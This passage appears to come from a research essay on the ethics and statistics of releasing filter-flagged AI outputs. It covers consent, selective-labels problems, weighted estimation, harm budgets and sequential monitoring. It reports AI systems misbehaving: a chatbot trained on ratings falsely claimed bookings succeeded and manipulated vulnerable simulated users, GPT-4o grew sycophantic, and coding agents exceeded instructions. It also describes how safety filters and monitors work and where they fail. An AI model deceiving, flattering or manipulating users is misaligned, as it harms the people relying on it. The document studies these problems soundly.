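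The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group of people with similar interests and exposure could consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel objects that they don't say whether the group must be unanimous. If it must, a single member can still block the technology. If a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the decision counts as consent. He therefore replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body, and relies on the conditions about withdrawal, vulnerable people and fair distribution to stop a majority from sacrificing a few people for its own benefit.

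Public approval seems a reasonable answer for risks that nobody can accept or refuse individually. When a developer can ask the people exposed, such as users who might see a flagged output, public approval is a weaker substitute for their consent. The difficulty of asking third parties doesn't excuse a developer from asking users. It also doesn't justify letting the developer decide for third parties, because the developer is even less able to speak for them than a public body is.

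### Delay and what regulators know

Waiting for approval also harms people. If the system in the two-month example is safe, limiting it to 10,000 people for a month means everyone else loses a total benefit of 90. Some of those people may have needed it badly, and critics of slow approval make the same point about driverless cars. Legal uncertainty can also discourage useful work. Gans cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that liability for implants would be extended.

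This objection is strong against holding back a whole product but weaker against limiting experiments with flagged outputs. The hypothetical developer withholds only 1 per cent of its outputs, so it can offer the rest while a regulator considers whether to let any of the flagged ones through. The delay would still hurt users whose harmless requests the filter blocks, and the regulator should count their losses. It shouldn't simply accept the developer's estimate of those losses, because the developer also loses money by waiting.

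A harder problem is that regulators usually know less about a system than the company that built it. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that making companies pay for damage works well when developers know much more than regulators, both largely agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment. They suggest this may explain why the United States relies more on lawsuits and the EU more on approval. For AI, disagreement about risk is large and victims may not know which system harmed them, so liability is unlikely to be enough.

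A speed limit makes some use of the company's better information, because the company can still go slower than the cap. But the regulator raises the cap based on evidence, much of which comes from the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company can't choose what the regulator learns. If the company can withhold failure data or avoid looking for failures, the regulator may raise the cap because the technology looks safer than it is. The regulator would therefore need its own access to the failure data, or inspectors inside the company, before it could rely on the guarantee.

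## What can be learned only by letting a flagged output through

Most of the six views allow some harm if the developer learns something from it that no safer method could show. For flagged outputs, there may be less of this to learn than it seems, because the developer can read an output without showing it to a user. A lender or payment company has a harder problem, because when it refuses a loan or payment, it usually gets no evidence about what would have happened.

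### Apple tasting

Computer scientists call this problem apple tasting. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) credit Helmbold and others with first analyzing it in 2000. Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner either tastes each one or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one. But only tasting shows whether an apple is good, so the learner can keep throwing away good apples without ever finding out. A spam filter is in the same position if users never look at the messages it removes.

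*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains that approving a payment reveals both what approval leads to and what blocking would have prevented, while blocking reveals neither. This differs from an ordinary bandit problem, in which every choice gives some information.

The missing feedback can be expensive. Take a learner that finds out the truth about every apple, including those it discards, and suppose that it would taste at most *M*₊ rotten apples and discard at most *M*₋ good ones. Helmbold and his co-authors showed how to turn it into a learner that sees only what it tastes, and whose expected number of mistakes over *T* apples is at most

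*M*₊ + 2√(*TM*₋).

If *M*₊ and *M*₋ are both 10 and there are 10,000 apples, this limit is about 642 mistakes, compared with 20 for the fully informed learner. The new learner has to choose partly at random, because otherwise it might never taste the good apples it has wrongly judged to be bad.

The difficulty depends on which kind of apple is rare. If only one variety is rotten, the learner can taste every apple until it finds a rotten one, then avoid that variety, making only one mistake. If only one variety out of infinitely many is good, a learner that discards nearly everything gets almost no feedback, and Raman and colleagues show that its mistakes can grow with the square root of the number of apples. A developer can therefore discover a filter's mistakes when it lets bad outputs through, but not when it blocks good ones. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose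 which apple to judge next, as a developer with a backlog of flagged outputs could, but a discarded apple still gives no feedback.

### Refused loans

The best-known examples outside computer science involve decisions about people. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that the cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, which makes it hard to tell whether a machine would decide better than the judge. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluators have to assess the new system with data that the old one produced.

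Lenders can underestimate defaults if they test a model only on customers they previously accepted. In a simulation in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), such a test suggested that 1.4 per cent of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the rate among new applicants was about 21 per cent. Real lenders occasionally check for this problem by lending to people they would normally refuse. Kreditech, a German company, gave loans to 1,967 customers without scoring them first, and they defaulted 1.7 times as often as customers it had accepted in the usual way (*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, 2019).

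A lender can more cheaply guess whether refused applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine ways of correcting for the missing outcomes on a real sample of randomly approved loans. The best reduced the average share of bad loans among those approved from 23.9 to 22.1 per cent, a fairly small gain. The worst, which assumed that every refused applicant would have defaulted, raised the share to 31.4 per cent. A developer that trains its next filter to treat every past flag as a proven harm makes the same assumption.

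Guessing is still attractive when most outcomes are unknown. The eBay records used in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contained about 3.91 million blocked payments and only 2.06 million payments with a known outcome. The researchers had a language model write a rule for scoring the blocked payments, based on evidence such as newer and older estimates of risk. At a setting that caught 80 per cent of fraud by value, 55 per cent of the money the new system blocked was fraudulent, compared with 47 per cent for the existing system. However, this kind of test can count fraud only where the outcome is known, so it can't show whether the guesses about blocked payments were right.

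Retraining on accepted cases alone can also entrench a mistake, because the rejected cases that might have corrected it never enter the data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which every accepted case turns out well, so retraining pushes the model to its maximum allowed confidence.

### Random release of blocked payments

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat published in 2018, describes how the payments company Stripe dealt with the lack of outcome data on payments it blocked. Stripe scores every payment for the risk of fraud. If it simply blocked every payment that scored above 50 out of 100, the threshold in Manapat's example, it could not tell how many of the blocked payments were honest, what would happen if it raised the threshold to 70, or how to train a good replacement model. The replacement would learn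 from records in which the old model had already removed the most obvious fraud.

The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5 per cent of the payments that the system would have blocked. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50 and would be blocked, but the company lets 5,000 of those through. Cardholders later dispute 4,000 of them as fraud. Each released payment stands for 20 similar ones, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. If another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, the filter catches 80,000 frauds out of 90,000, or 89 per cent. When the company trains its next model, it gives each released payment 20 times the weight of one that scored below 50.

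Releasing flagged payments at the same rate regardless of score makes little sense. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud, so the company loses money by releasing it and learns little, whereas one that scores 51 could easily be honest. Manapat therefore recommends releasing many payments just above the threshold and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 of those with the highest scores. He compares this to having $10,000 a month to spend on deliberate fraud losses, which is a small harm budget. The company can then use the same records to test any number of new models and thresholds, while an ordinary comparison of two live systems tests only those two.

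Very small release rates made Stripe's estimates of its filter's performance unstable. The estimates covered the previous 90 days, and a released payment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of release counted as 10,000 payments. The estimate therefore jumped whenever one such payment entered or left the 90-day window. Stripe also had to choose what unit to release. A fraudster whose card is declined will try again, so the attempts are not independent. Manapat's solution is to release or block everything in a payment session together.

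Insurers face a similar choice about which claims to investigate. They usually pick the most suspicious ones, and *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that this can give them a wrong picture of what fraud looks like. It recommends choosing claims at random, with a probability proportional to how suspicious they seem. Stripe's rule is nearly the reverse, because releasing a suspicious payment causes a loss, whereas investigating a suspicious claim prevents one.

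### Weighting each case by its chance of release

The general method is called inverse-probability weighting. Let *N* be the number of flagged outputs, *p*ᵢ the chance that the developer shows output *i*, and *h*ᵢ the harm that output does if someone sees it. Then

estimated harm per flagged output = (1/*N*) × (sum of *h*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ over the outputs shown).

This estimate is right on average. Output *i* enters the sum with probability *p*ᵢ and then contributes *h*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ, so its expected contribution is *h*ᵢ, exactly what it would have been if the developer had shown everything. The chances may differ from one output to the next, as long as the developer records them and none is zero. (Manapat divides by the total weight of the released cases instead of by *N*, which often makes the result steadier.)

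The developer must choose at random which flagged outputs to release. If staff release only the ones that look safe to them, those outputs will do less harm than the withheld ones would have, and the developer will have no recorded release probabilities to correct for the difference.

### What a withheld text already reveals

A withheld answer can still be read in full, unlike a blocked payment, which leaves only a risk score and some details of the purchase. An expert can often tell from the text alone that a drug dose is wrong or that a reply encourages self-harm. Letting the output through adds only evidence of how the user reacts, where the conversation goes, and what the advice or action does in the world.

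For many flagged outputs, seeing what happens when they are let through teaches the developer very little. The developer already knows, for example, that working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous. For others, such as a spreadsheet macro that deleted a user's data, what happened is most of what the developer wants to know. The effect can also depend on the user, since the same blunt reply about a failing marriage may help one person and devastate another.

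Researchers can sometimes estimate users' reactions from existing records. Language models write with some randomness, so the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical risky prompts. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, treats this variation as a rough experiment and compares what users did next, weighting each conversation by how likely a refusal was for that kind of prompt. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

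This method avoids a direct experiment, which would have required a company to answer risky prompts on purpose. But it assumes that nothing outside the measured features of a prompt affects both whether the model refuses and what the user does next. It also measures whether people keep talking, which is a poor guide to harm, since someone who has just received dangerous advice may leave satisfied. And it doesn't work for requests the model always refuses, because there are no answered requests to compare them with.

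### Who sees the output under each method

Developers have several ways to study flagged outputs, and they expose different people:

| Method | Who sees the flagged output | What it adds to the filter's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Reviewers | A judgement of the text |
| Shadow mode | Any user who would have received it without the filter | The filter's decisions on real traffic, and what users did next |
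| Staff exposure | Employees | Effects on real work, with quick reports |
| Volunteer exposure | People who have agreed to take part | Reactions of people who may be expecting faults |
| Public exposure | Ordinary users | Reactions and effects in normal use |

Expert review should come first because it exposes no users to the flagged outputs and can settle many cases. Reviewers can set aside outputs that are plainly dangerous and those that the filter plainly misjudged. The developer then needs to consider letting through only the outputs whose effect depends on the user. Expert labels are noisy, but adding a second reviewer is much better than risking an injury. Deployment simulation produces more outputs to review, but it also can't show how they would affect real users.

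Shadow mode means running a filter on live traffic and recording its decisions without enforcing them, so users still receive whatever the filter flags. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a guide for businesses that use its AI services, describes an "Annotate only" setting that labels content without blocking it and requires Microsoft's approval. Shadow mode adds no risk when the filter is new, because users would have seen the same outputs anyway. But if the invented developer switched its existing filter to shadow mode for 30 days, users would receive all 60,000 flagged outputs, about 3,000 of them harmful.

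*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran a filter against requests for help with weapons in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The filter flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. An earlier version had added 0.38 per cent to the refusal rate in a test reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), but that test used only 5,000 conversations. At the new rate, a sample of that size would contain only two or three flags, so measuring such a rare event takes much more traffic.

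Before the filter is switched on, its flag rate is useful for estimating how often it would interrupt people, but it doesn't show how often the filter is right. At a million queries a day, a flag rate of 0.05 per cent produces 500 flags, and somebody has to read them to find out whether they came from people trying to build a weapon or from chemistry students. To find out what the filter missed, Cunningham and colleagues relied on people who were trying to break it.

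Shadow mode is very good at exposing false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for a live agent system. One of the monitor's rules treated repeated stock phrases as a sign of fabricated content, and on its first day in shadow mode it went off because about ten sources all included a star rating. The developers corrected the rule that day, and the monitor raised no alarms over the next 26 days. That is reassuring about false alarms, but a monitor that never goes off gives no evidence that it would catch a real fabrication.

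Exposing staff to a model's failures supplies real examples, but slowly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that decides whether the company's coding agent can act without asking the user. On 10,000 actions from employees' own work, the filter wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of the agent going dangerously beyond its instructions, and the filter let 17 per cent of them through. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. The set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to notice and label it. It therefore leaves out cases that nobody noticed, which may be the ones a filter is also most likely to miss.

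Study participants can react to a flagged output without suffering its effects. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the agent asked permission to run a clearly dangerous command. The study changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester agreed. Testers refused 13.6 per cent of the time, while the filter blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

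This design is excellent because it measures the user's reaction without causing the harm. The results show that a developer can't count on users to catch what a filter lets through. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with real files to lose, and real users may refuse more often. The method also works only when the developer can separate what the user sees from what the computer does. That isn't possible with flagged medical advice, because reading it exposes the user to the potential harm.

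Anthropic also examined sessions of ordinary use that its safety systems had already flagged and whose users had agreed to let the company use their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions in which people approved actions themselves, and in 2.4 per cent of those that used the filter. This is evidence about real consequences, but users were not assigned at random, and people who choose to approve every action may be doing riskier work.

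### Thirty days of letting through one per cent

Suppose the invented developer lets through a random 1 per cent of the 2,000 outputs it withholds each day. After 30 days, it has shown 600. If 1 in 20 is harmful, as it believes, about 30 of them did harm, and the estimated rate is 30/600, or 5 per cent. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/600) ≈ 0.017,

so the result is 5 per cent, give or take 1.7 percentage points. This assumes that the developer learns of every harm.

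A trial with a quarter as many outputs would harm about seven or eight people instead of 30, and the margin of error would only double, to 3.5 percentage points. Most developers should therefore start with the smaller trial and continue only if the result is too imprecise to act on.

The margin is also too narrow if the outputs are related, for example because a person harmed once is more likely to be harmed again. If the 600 outputs went to 100 people, six each, with a correlation of 0.2 between outputs shown to the same person, the margin would rise to about 2.5 points. As at Stripe, the developer should decide at random whether to let flagged outputs through for a whole conversation or user, and use that as the unit when calculating the margin.

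The developer can reduce the harm by showing fewer of the outputs that the filter scores as most dangerous. Suppose that 40,000 of the month's 60,000 flagged outputs have borderline scores and a harm rate of 2 per cent, and the other 20,000 have high scores and a rate of 11 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent. The developer shows 1.4 per cent of the borderline outputs and 0.2 per cent of the high-scoring ones, which again makes 600. About 16 people come to harm instead of 30. But each harmful output with a high score counts as 500, which moves the estimate of the overall rate by 0.8 percentage points, and the margin of error roughly doubles. This is a good exchange if the developer wants to know whether borderline outputs are safe to release, but if it wants the overall rate, the quarter-size trial gives about the same precision with half the harm.

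An average is also not much help in building a better filter, which has to separate harmful outputs from harmless ones. If the 600 outputs fall equally into 20 kinds, there are only 30 of each. For a kind that does harm 5 per cent of the time, there is about a 21 per cent chance that none of the 30 will do harm.

### When the trial is worth its harm

Whether to run the trial depends on what the developer would do with the result. If the developer would keep the same filter regardless, the trial harms 30 people without any benefit.

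Let one unit be the benefit of a harmless answer that the filter now withholds, and let *s* be the severity of a harmful one in the same units. If a harmless answer saves the user five minutes and a harmful one costs 50, then *s* is 10. Showing *m* outputs, of which a share *r* do harm, has a

net cost of *mrs* − *m*(1 − *r*),

because the harmless ones are useful to the people who receive them. For the full trial, this is 30*s* − 570.

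Now suppose that the trial might lead to a better filter, which would release *G* more harmless outputs a day but also *K* more harmful ones. The developer would use it for *D* days before replacing it, and the trial raises the chance of getting it by *q*. The expected value of the trial's information is then

*qD*(*G* − *Ks*),

or zero if *Ks* is greater than *G*, since the developer would not adopt such a filter. The trial is worthwhile if this value exceeds the net cost.

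Suppose that the better filter would release 380 more harmless outputs a day, a fifth of those now withheld, and one more harmful one. The developer would use it for 180 days, and the trial raises the chance of getting it by 50 per cent. The value is 90 × (380 − *s*), and the answer depends on the severity:

| Severity (*s*) | Loss from one harmful output, if a harmless one saves five minutes | Net cost of trial | Value of information | Run the trial? |
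|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 minutes | −270 | 33,300 | Yes |
| 100 | About a day's work | 2,430 | 25,200 | Yes |
| 300 | About three days' work | 8,430 | 7,200 | No |
| 1,000 | About two weeks' work | 29,430 | 0 | No |

The answer changes at a severity of about 290. Below 19, the trial does more good than harm even if the developer learns nothing, which suggests the filter should not withhold these outputs.

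*q* is probably the least certain figure, and a developer that wants to run the trial can easily exaggerate it. *q* should include only what the trial adds to safer methods. If expert review alone would give a 40 per cent chance of finding the same filter, and the trial raises this to 50 per cent, then *q* is 0.1 and the limit falls from 290 to about 154. The difference between language models and payments matters most here. Stripe learns almost nothing by looking at a blocked payment, so it can count nearly all the value of a better filter in favour of releasing some payments, whereas a language model developer has to subtract everything its reviewers could have found without the trial.

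The longer the filter will remain in use, the more severe the harm can be before the trial stops being justified. With *q* back at 0.5, if the developer will replace the filter after 30 days, the trial is justified only up to a severity of about 139. Doubling the original 180 days raises the limit only to about 328. The limit stays below 380 however long the period is, because at that severity the new filter is no better than the old one.

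The calculation changes if the failure data also help the filter stop harmful outputs that it currently misses. If the new filter would let through one fewer harmful output a day, then on these figures the trial would harm 30 people and prevent an expected 90 equally serious harms. Its benefits would therefore outweigh its harms at any level of severity. This is the strongest case for exploration, but it depends on a prediction about the new filter, and even a large net benefit does not replace the users' consent.

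### Categories that the developer never lets through

If outputs of some kind have no chance of being shown, inverse-probability weighting can't estimate how much harm those outputs do. Data on other kinds of output can help only if the developer assumes that the kinds are similar. The methods described earlier for judging a new policy from old records have the same limitation.

Some developers deliberately give up this information. Anthropic's filter for its coding agent is designed never to approve "hard denies", which include sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. The company will therefore never learn from the filter's approvals how many of these transfers would have been harmless. But a wrong refusal does very little harm, because users who want the transfer can switch the filter off or run the command themselves, while a leaked password may do a great deal of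 harm and can't be taken back.

Releasing such outputs very rarely can be the worst choice, because the developer takes a serious risk and learns almost nothing. Suppose that 200 of the invented developer's daily flags belong to a dangerous category, and it shows users one in 10,000 of these outputs, or about seven a year. If 5 per cent of outputs in this category are harmful, there is about a 30 per cent chance that someone comes to harm during the year. If all seven turn out to be harmless, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the harm rate is below 35 per cent.

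A permanent refusal is right when a single harm would outweigh anything the developer could learn, or when the developer can tell whether the output is dangerous by reading it. Instructions for making a weapon meet both conditions. Permanent refusal is harder to defend when withholding an answer can itself hurt people, as with questions about treating an overdose. The developer should then at least have doctors read a random sample of the withheld answers to find correct ones that the filter should have let through.

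## Whether harm can be counted while a release is running

A developer can stop before it exceeds a harm budget only if it knows how much harm has happened. Some harms are easy to count because users complain at once, such as when a program deletes their files. Others are harder to count because they come from answers that users like. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT overly agreeable. The update did well on the company's own measures, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

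### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

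The checks before release gave conflicting results. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though none identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' ratings and released the update.

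The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving. It was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night staff changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI responded quickly to the sycophantic GPT‑4o update, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had seriously harmed one in a million of them, it would have harmed 500 people. OpenAI's account doesn't estimate how many people were harmed, and the measurements it describes could not have produced an estimate, because they recorded whether people liked the replies.

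OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an extra trial stage for users who opt in. It also said it would block a release over behaviour or personality problems, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trials overrule the expert testers. That seems right, but testers' impressions can only give a developer a reason to wait, and it can't use them to work out how much of a harm budget is left.

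### How approval and harm can rise together

People usually rate an answer before they see its consequences. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users who wanted to book tickets. The booking tool failed, but the users couldn't see the error. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, because they gave worse ratings when it admitted the failure. A real customer would have learned at the airport that there was no booking, long after rating the chatbot.

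Users may never notice the harm that flattery does them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves as 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality. The study measured intentions rather than actions and deliberately avoided serious conflicts, but its randomized design makes it good evidence that the same replies can please people and worsen their judgement.

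Ratings from real use show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to look for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. Users who had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values gave ratings well below average, often because they already regretted what they had done. Ratings are therefore a reasonable guide only to harms that users notice immediately.

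### Evidence on vulnerable users

*OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns* reports OpenAI's estimate that, in a typical week, 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent show signs of planning or intending suicide, and 0.15 per cent show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million people. These figures do not show whether ChatGPT caused these conditions.

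Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring harm. In 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, they found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent. They also found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent, and signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users came to believe they were under surveillance, and ended relationships or prepared public announcements as a result. Most of them still held the belief when the conversation ended. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures a likely lower bound, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so.

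Plaintiffs make much graver claims, which courts have yet to test. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese summary of an Associated Press report, describes seven suits filed in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. In October 2026, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight new complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that month, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

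In another October suit, covered in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman who died earlier in the year allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to come off her anti-seizure drug. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death. If the claim is true, a count that depends on lawsuits would have missed the death for months.

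### When most harms go unreported

Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 harms and learns of one harm in five. On average, it will have used up the budget by the time it receives the 20th report. If it waits for 100 reports, it will have allowed about 500 harms.

Stopping at 20 reports is still too late if the developer wants to be confident of staying within the budget. Chance affects which harms people report, so there is a 46 per cent probability that more than 100 harms have occurred by the 20th report. To reduce that probability to 5 per cent, the developer has to stop at the 14th report.

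These figures also assume that the developer knows the detection rate. If it learns of only one harm in ten, 14 reports mean about 140 harms. The developer can estimate the rate by counting harms with two methods. Suppose users report 30 harms, an automatic search of conversations finds 40, and 12 appear on both lists. The search found 12 of the 30 reported harms, or 40 per cent, so its 40 findings suggest a total of about 100. But this works only if harms missed by one method are no more likely to be missed by the other. Neither method is likely to find the person who is content with a false belief, so the estimated total will usually be too low.

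Safety test results don't show how many people a release is harming. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates on its tests for emotional reliance and mental health don't represent average traffic, because the company built the tests from cases its models handled badly. A developer therefore can't multiply such rates by its number of users to count the people it has harmed.

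### When reports arrive late

If reports take a week to arrive, the developer has to reserve enough of the budget for a week of harm that it can't yet see. Let *B* be the budget, *q* the share of harms that the developer learns of, *r* the number of harms a day, and *d* the delay in days, including the time it takes to withdraw the system. The developer should stop when

number of reports = *q* × (*B* − *r* × *d*).

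The invented developer lets through 200 flagged outputs a day, of which 1 in 20 does harm, so *r* is 10. With a budget of 100 and a delay of seven days, it must reserve 70 harms. If it learns of one harm in five, it has to stop at the sixth report. If it lets through only 20 outputs a day, it needs to reserve 7 harms and can wait for the 18th. (Both figures are averages, so a careful developer would stop sooner.)

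The developer has to choose *r* before it has any results. If the true rate is 20 harms a day, 140 harms occur in a week, and the developer exceeds the budget before the first report arrives. No stopping rule can prevent this, so the developer has to begin with a smaller release.

### When harm falls on a small group

An average over all users can hide a high rate of harm among a few. Take a trial with 10,000 users, of whom 15 show signs of planning suicide, in line with OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent. Suppose the new model seriously harms one in 20 such people and nobody else. The trial would then have a 46 per cent chance of harming no one. If the developer then released the model to 100 million people, it would harm about 7,500 of the 150,000 at risk. The rate of harm across all users would still be less than one in 13,000.

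The problem is even harder to see in average approval. If all 15 vulnerable users in the trial went from liking the chatbot to disliking it, overall approval would fall by 0.15 percentage points. A one-point rise among everyone else would more than offset that.

Vulnerable users may also give good ratings to the replies that harm them. In another of the 2024 simulations, Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the users easy to manipulate. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from details of their background and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with the others. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no substantial change. The simulation shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not how common it is in real products, because the users were simulated.

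The obvious remedy is to count harm separately for each group. But it is often hard to tell who is vulnerable, and trying to find out means examining sensitive conversations. A company can at least separate conversations by subject. Sharma and colleagues found at least a moderate risk of distorting beliefs, judgements or actions in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software. Software conversations made up about 40 per cent of the total, which pulls the average down.

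An overall score can also hide changes in particular kinds of behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed models by known amounts and tried to detect the change from the models' answers. A single overall score would have missed it because only some of the measured traits changed.

### Checking the count repeatedly

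Even a complete and prompt count varies by chance, so the developer needs a way to tell a real increase in harm from bad luck. An ordinary significance test has a fixed chance of a false alarm, often 5 per cent, but only if the developer looks at the data once, at a time chosen beforehand. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19 per cent with ten evenly spaced looks and about 37 per cent with a hundred. A developer who keeps testing every day will eventually get a false alarm even if the rate of harm hasn't changed.

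Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated 1,000 streams of data with an allowed error rate of 10 per cent. The ordinary method stayed within the limit when they checked once, but soon exceeded it when they checked continuously. Dividing the allowed error among all the checks keeps the error rate within the limit, but makes the test much slower to detect real changes.

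A confidence sequence is a better solution. It is a series of ranges, one for each moment, constructed so that

probability that every range contains the true value ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *α* is the allowed chance of error. As with the bound on new kinds of failure in testing, the developer can look and stop whenever it likes. In return, each range is wider than an ordinary one based on the same data.

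*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) bases one such guarantee on an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, and a gambler who starts with 1 unit has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The test therefore raises an alarm when the gambler reaches 20.

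Suppose the claim is that 5 per cent of flagged outputs do harm. A fair bet could double the gambler's money after each harmful output and reduce it by about 5.3 per cent after each harmless one. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the gambler will typically reach 20 times the starting amount after roughly 150 outputs, about 15 of them harmful. If the true rate is 6 per cent, even the best bet for that rate takes about 3,000 outputs, about 180 of them harmful. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that smaller increases in harm take longer to detect. A small increase can therefore do more extra harm before the alarm than a large one. In this example, a true rate of 6 per cent produces about 30 more harmful outputs than a 5 per cent rate would have by the time of the alarm, while a true rate of 10 per cent produces only 7 or 8 more.

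Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to monitor a released system as follows:

1. Before release, the developer chooses a measure of error and how large an increase it will tolerate.
2. It tests the system on a sample with known answers and computes an upper bound on the normal error rate.
3. After release, it updates a lower bound on the average error rate so far whenever new results arrive. Results may arrive late or in batches.
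4. It raises an alarm when the lower bound after release exceeds the upper bound from before by more than the tolerated amount.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error rates allowed for the two bounds, even if the kinds of request change over time. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on a program that reads handwritten digits. The method raised no alarm for several image distortions that didn't affect accuracy much, and consistently raised one for a distortion that did.

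But the guarantee limits false alarms, not missed harm. The alarm stays off until there is strong evidence that the system has become worse, so a developer with little data will get no warning even if it has. This suits a company for which interruptions are expensive, but a developer with a harm budget should expand the release only when an upper bound on harm is below that budget.

The method averages over time, as a limit on lost performance does, so a long good record can hide a recent rise in harm. Suppose the limit is 1.5 per cent, and harm affects 1 per cent of outputs for 100 days and then 3 per cent. The average won't reach the limit for another 33 days. One remedy is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This gives up the limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the average time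 to the first one is at least 100 days.

### Tests on language models

Richter and colleagues used the betting method to compare three language models with altered versions of themselves. They removed each model's safety training in stages, gave the original and altered versions the same prompts, and scored the answers for toxicity. The test usually needed a few hundred prompts to detect a change. It detected even the least altered versions of one model in almost 80 per cent of runs of up to 2,000 prompts, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent.

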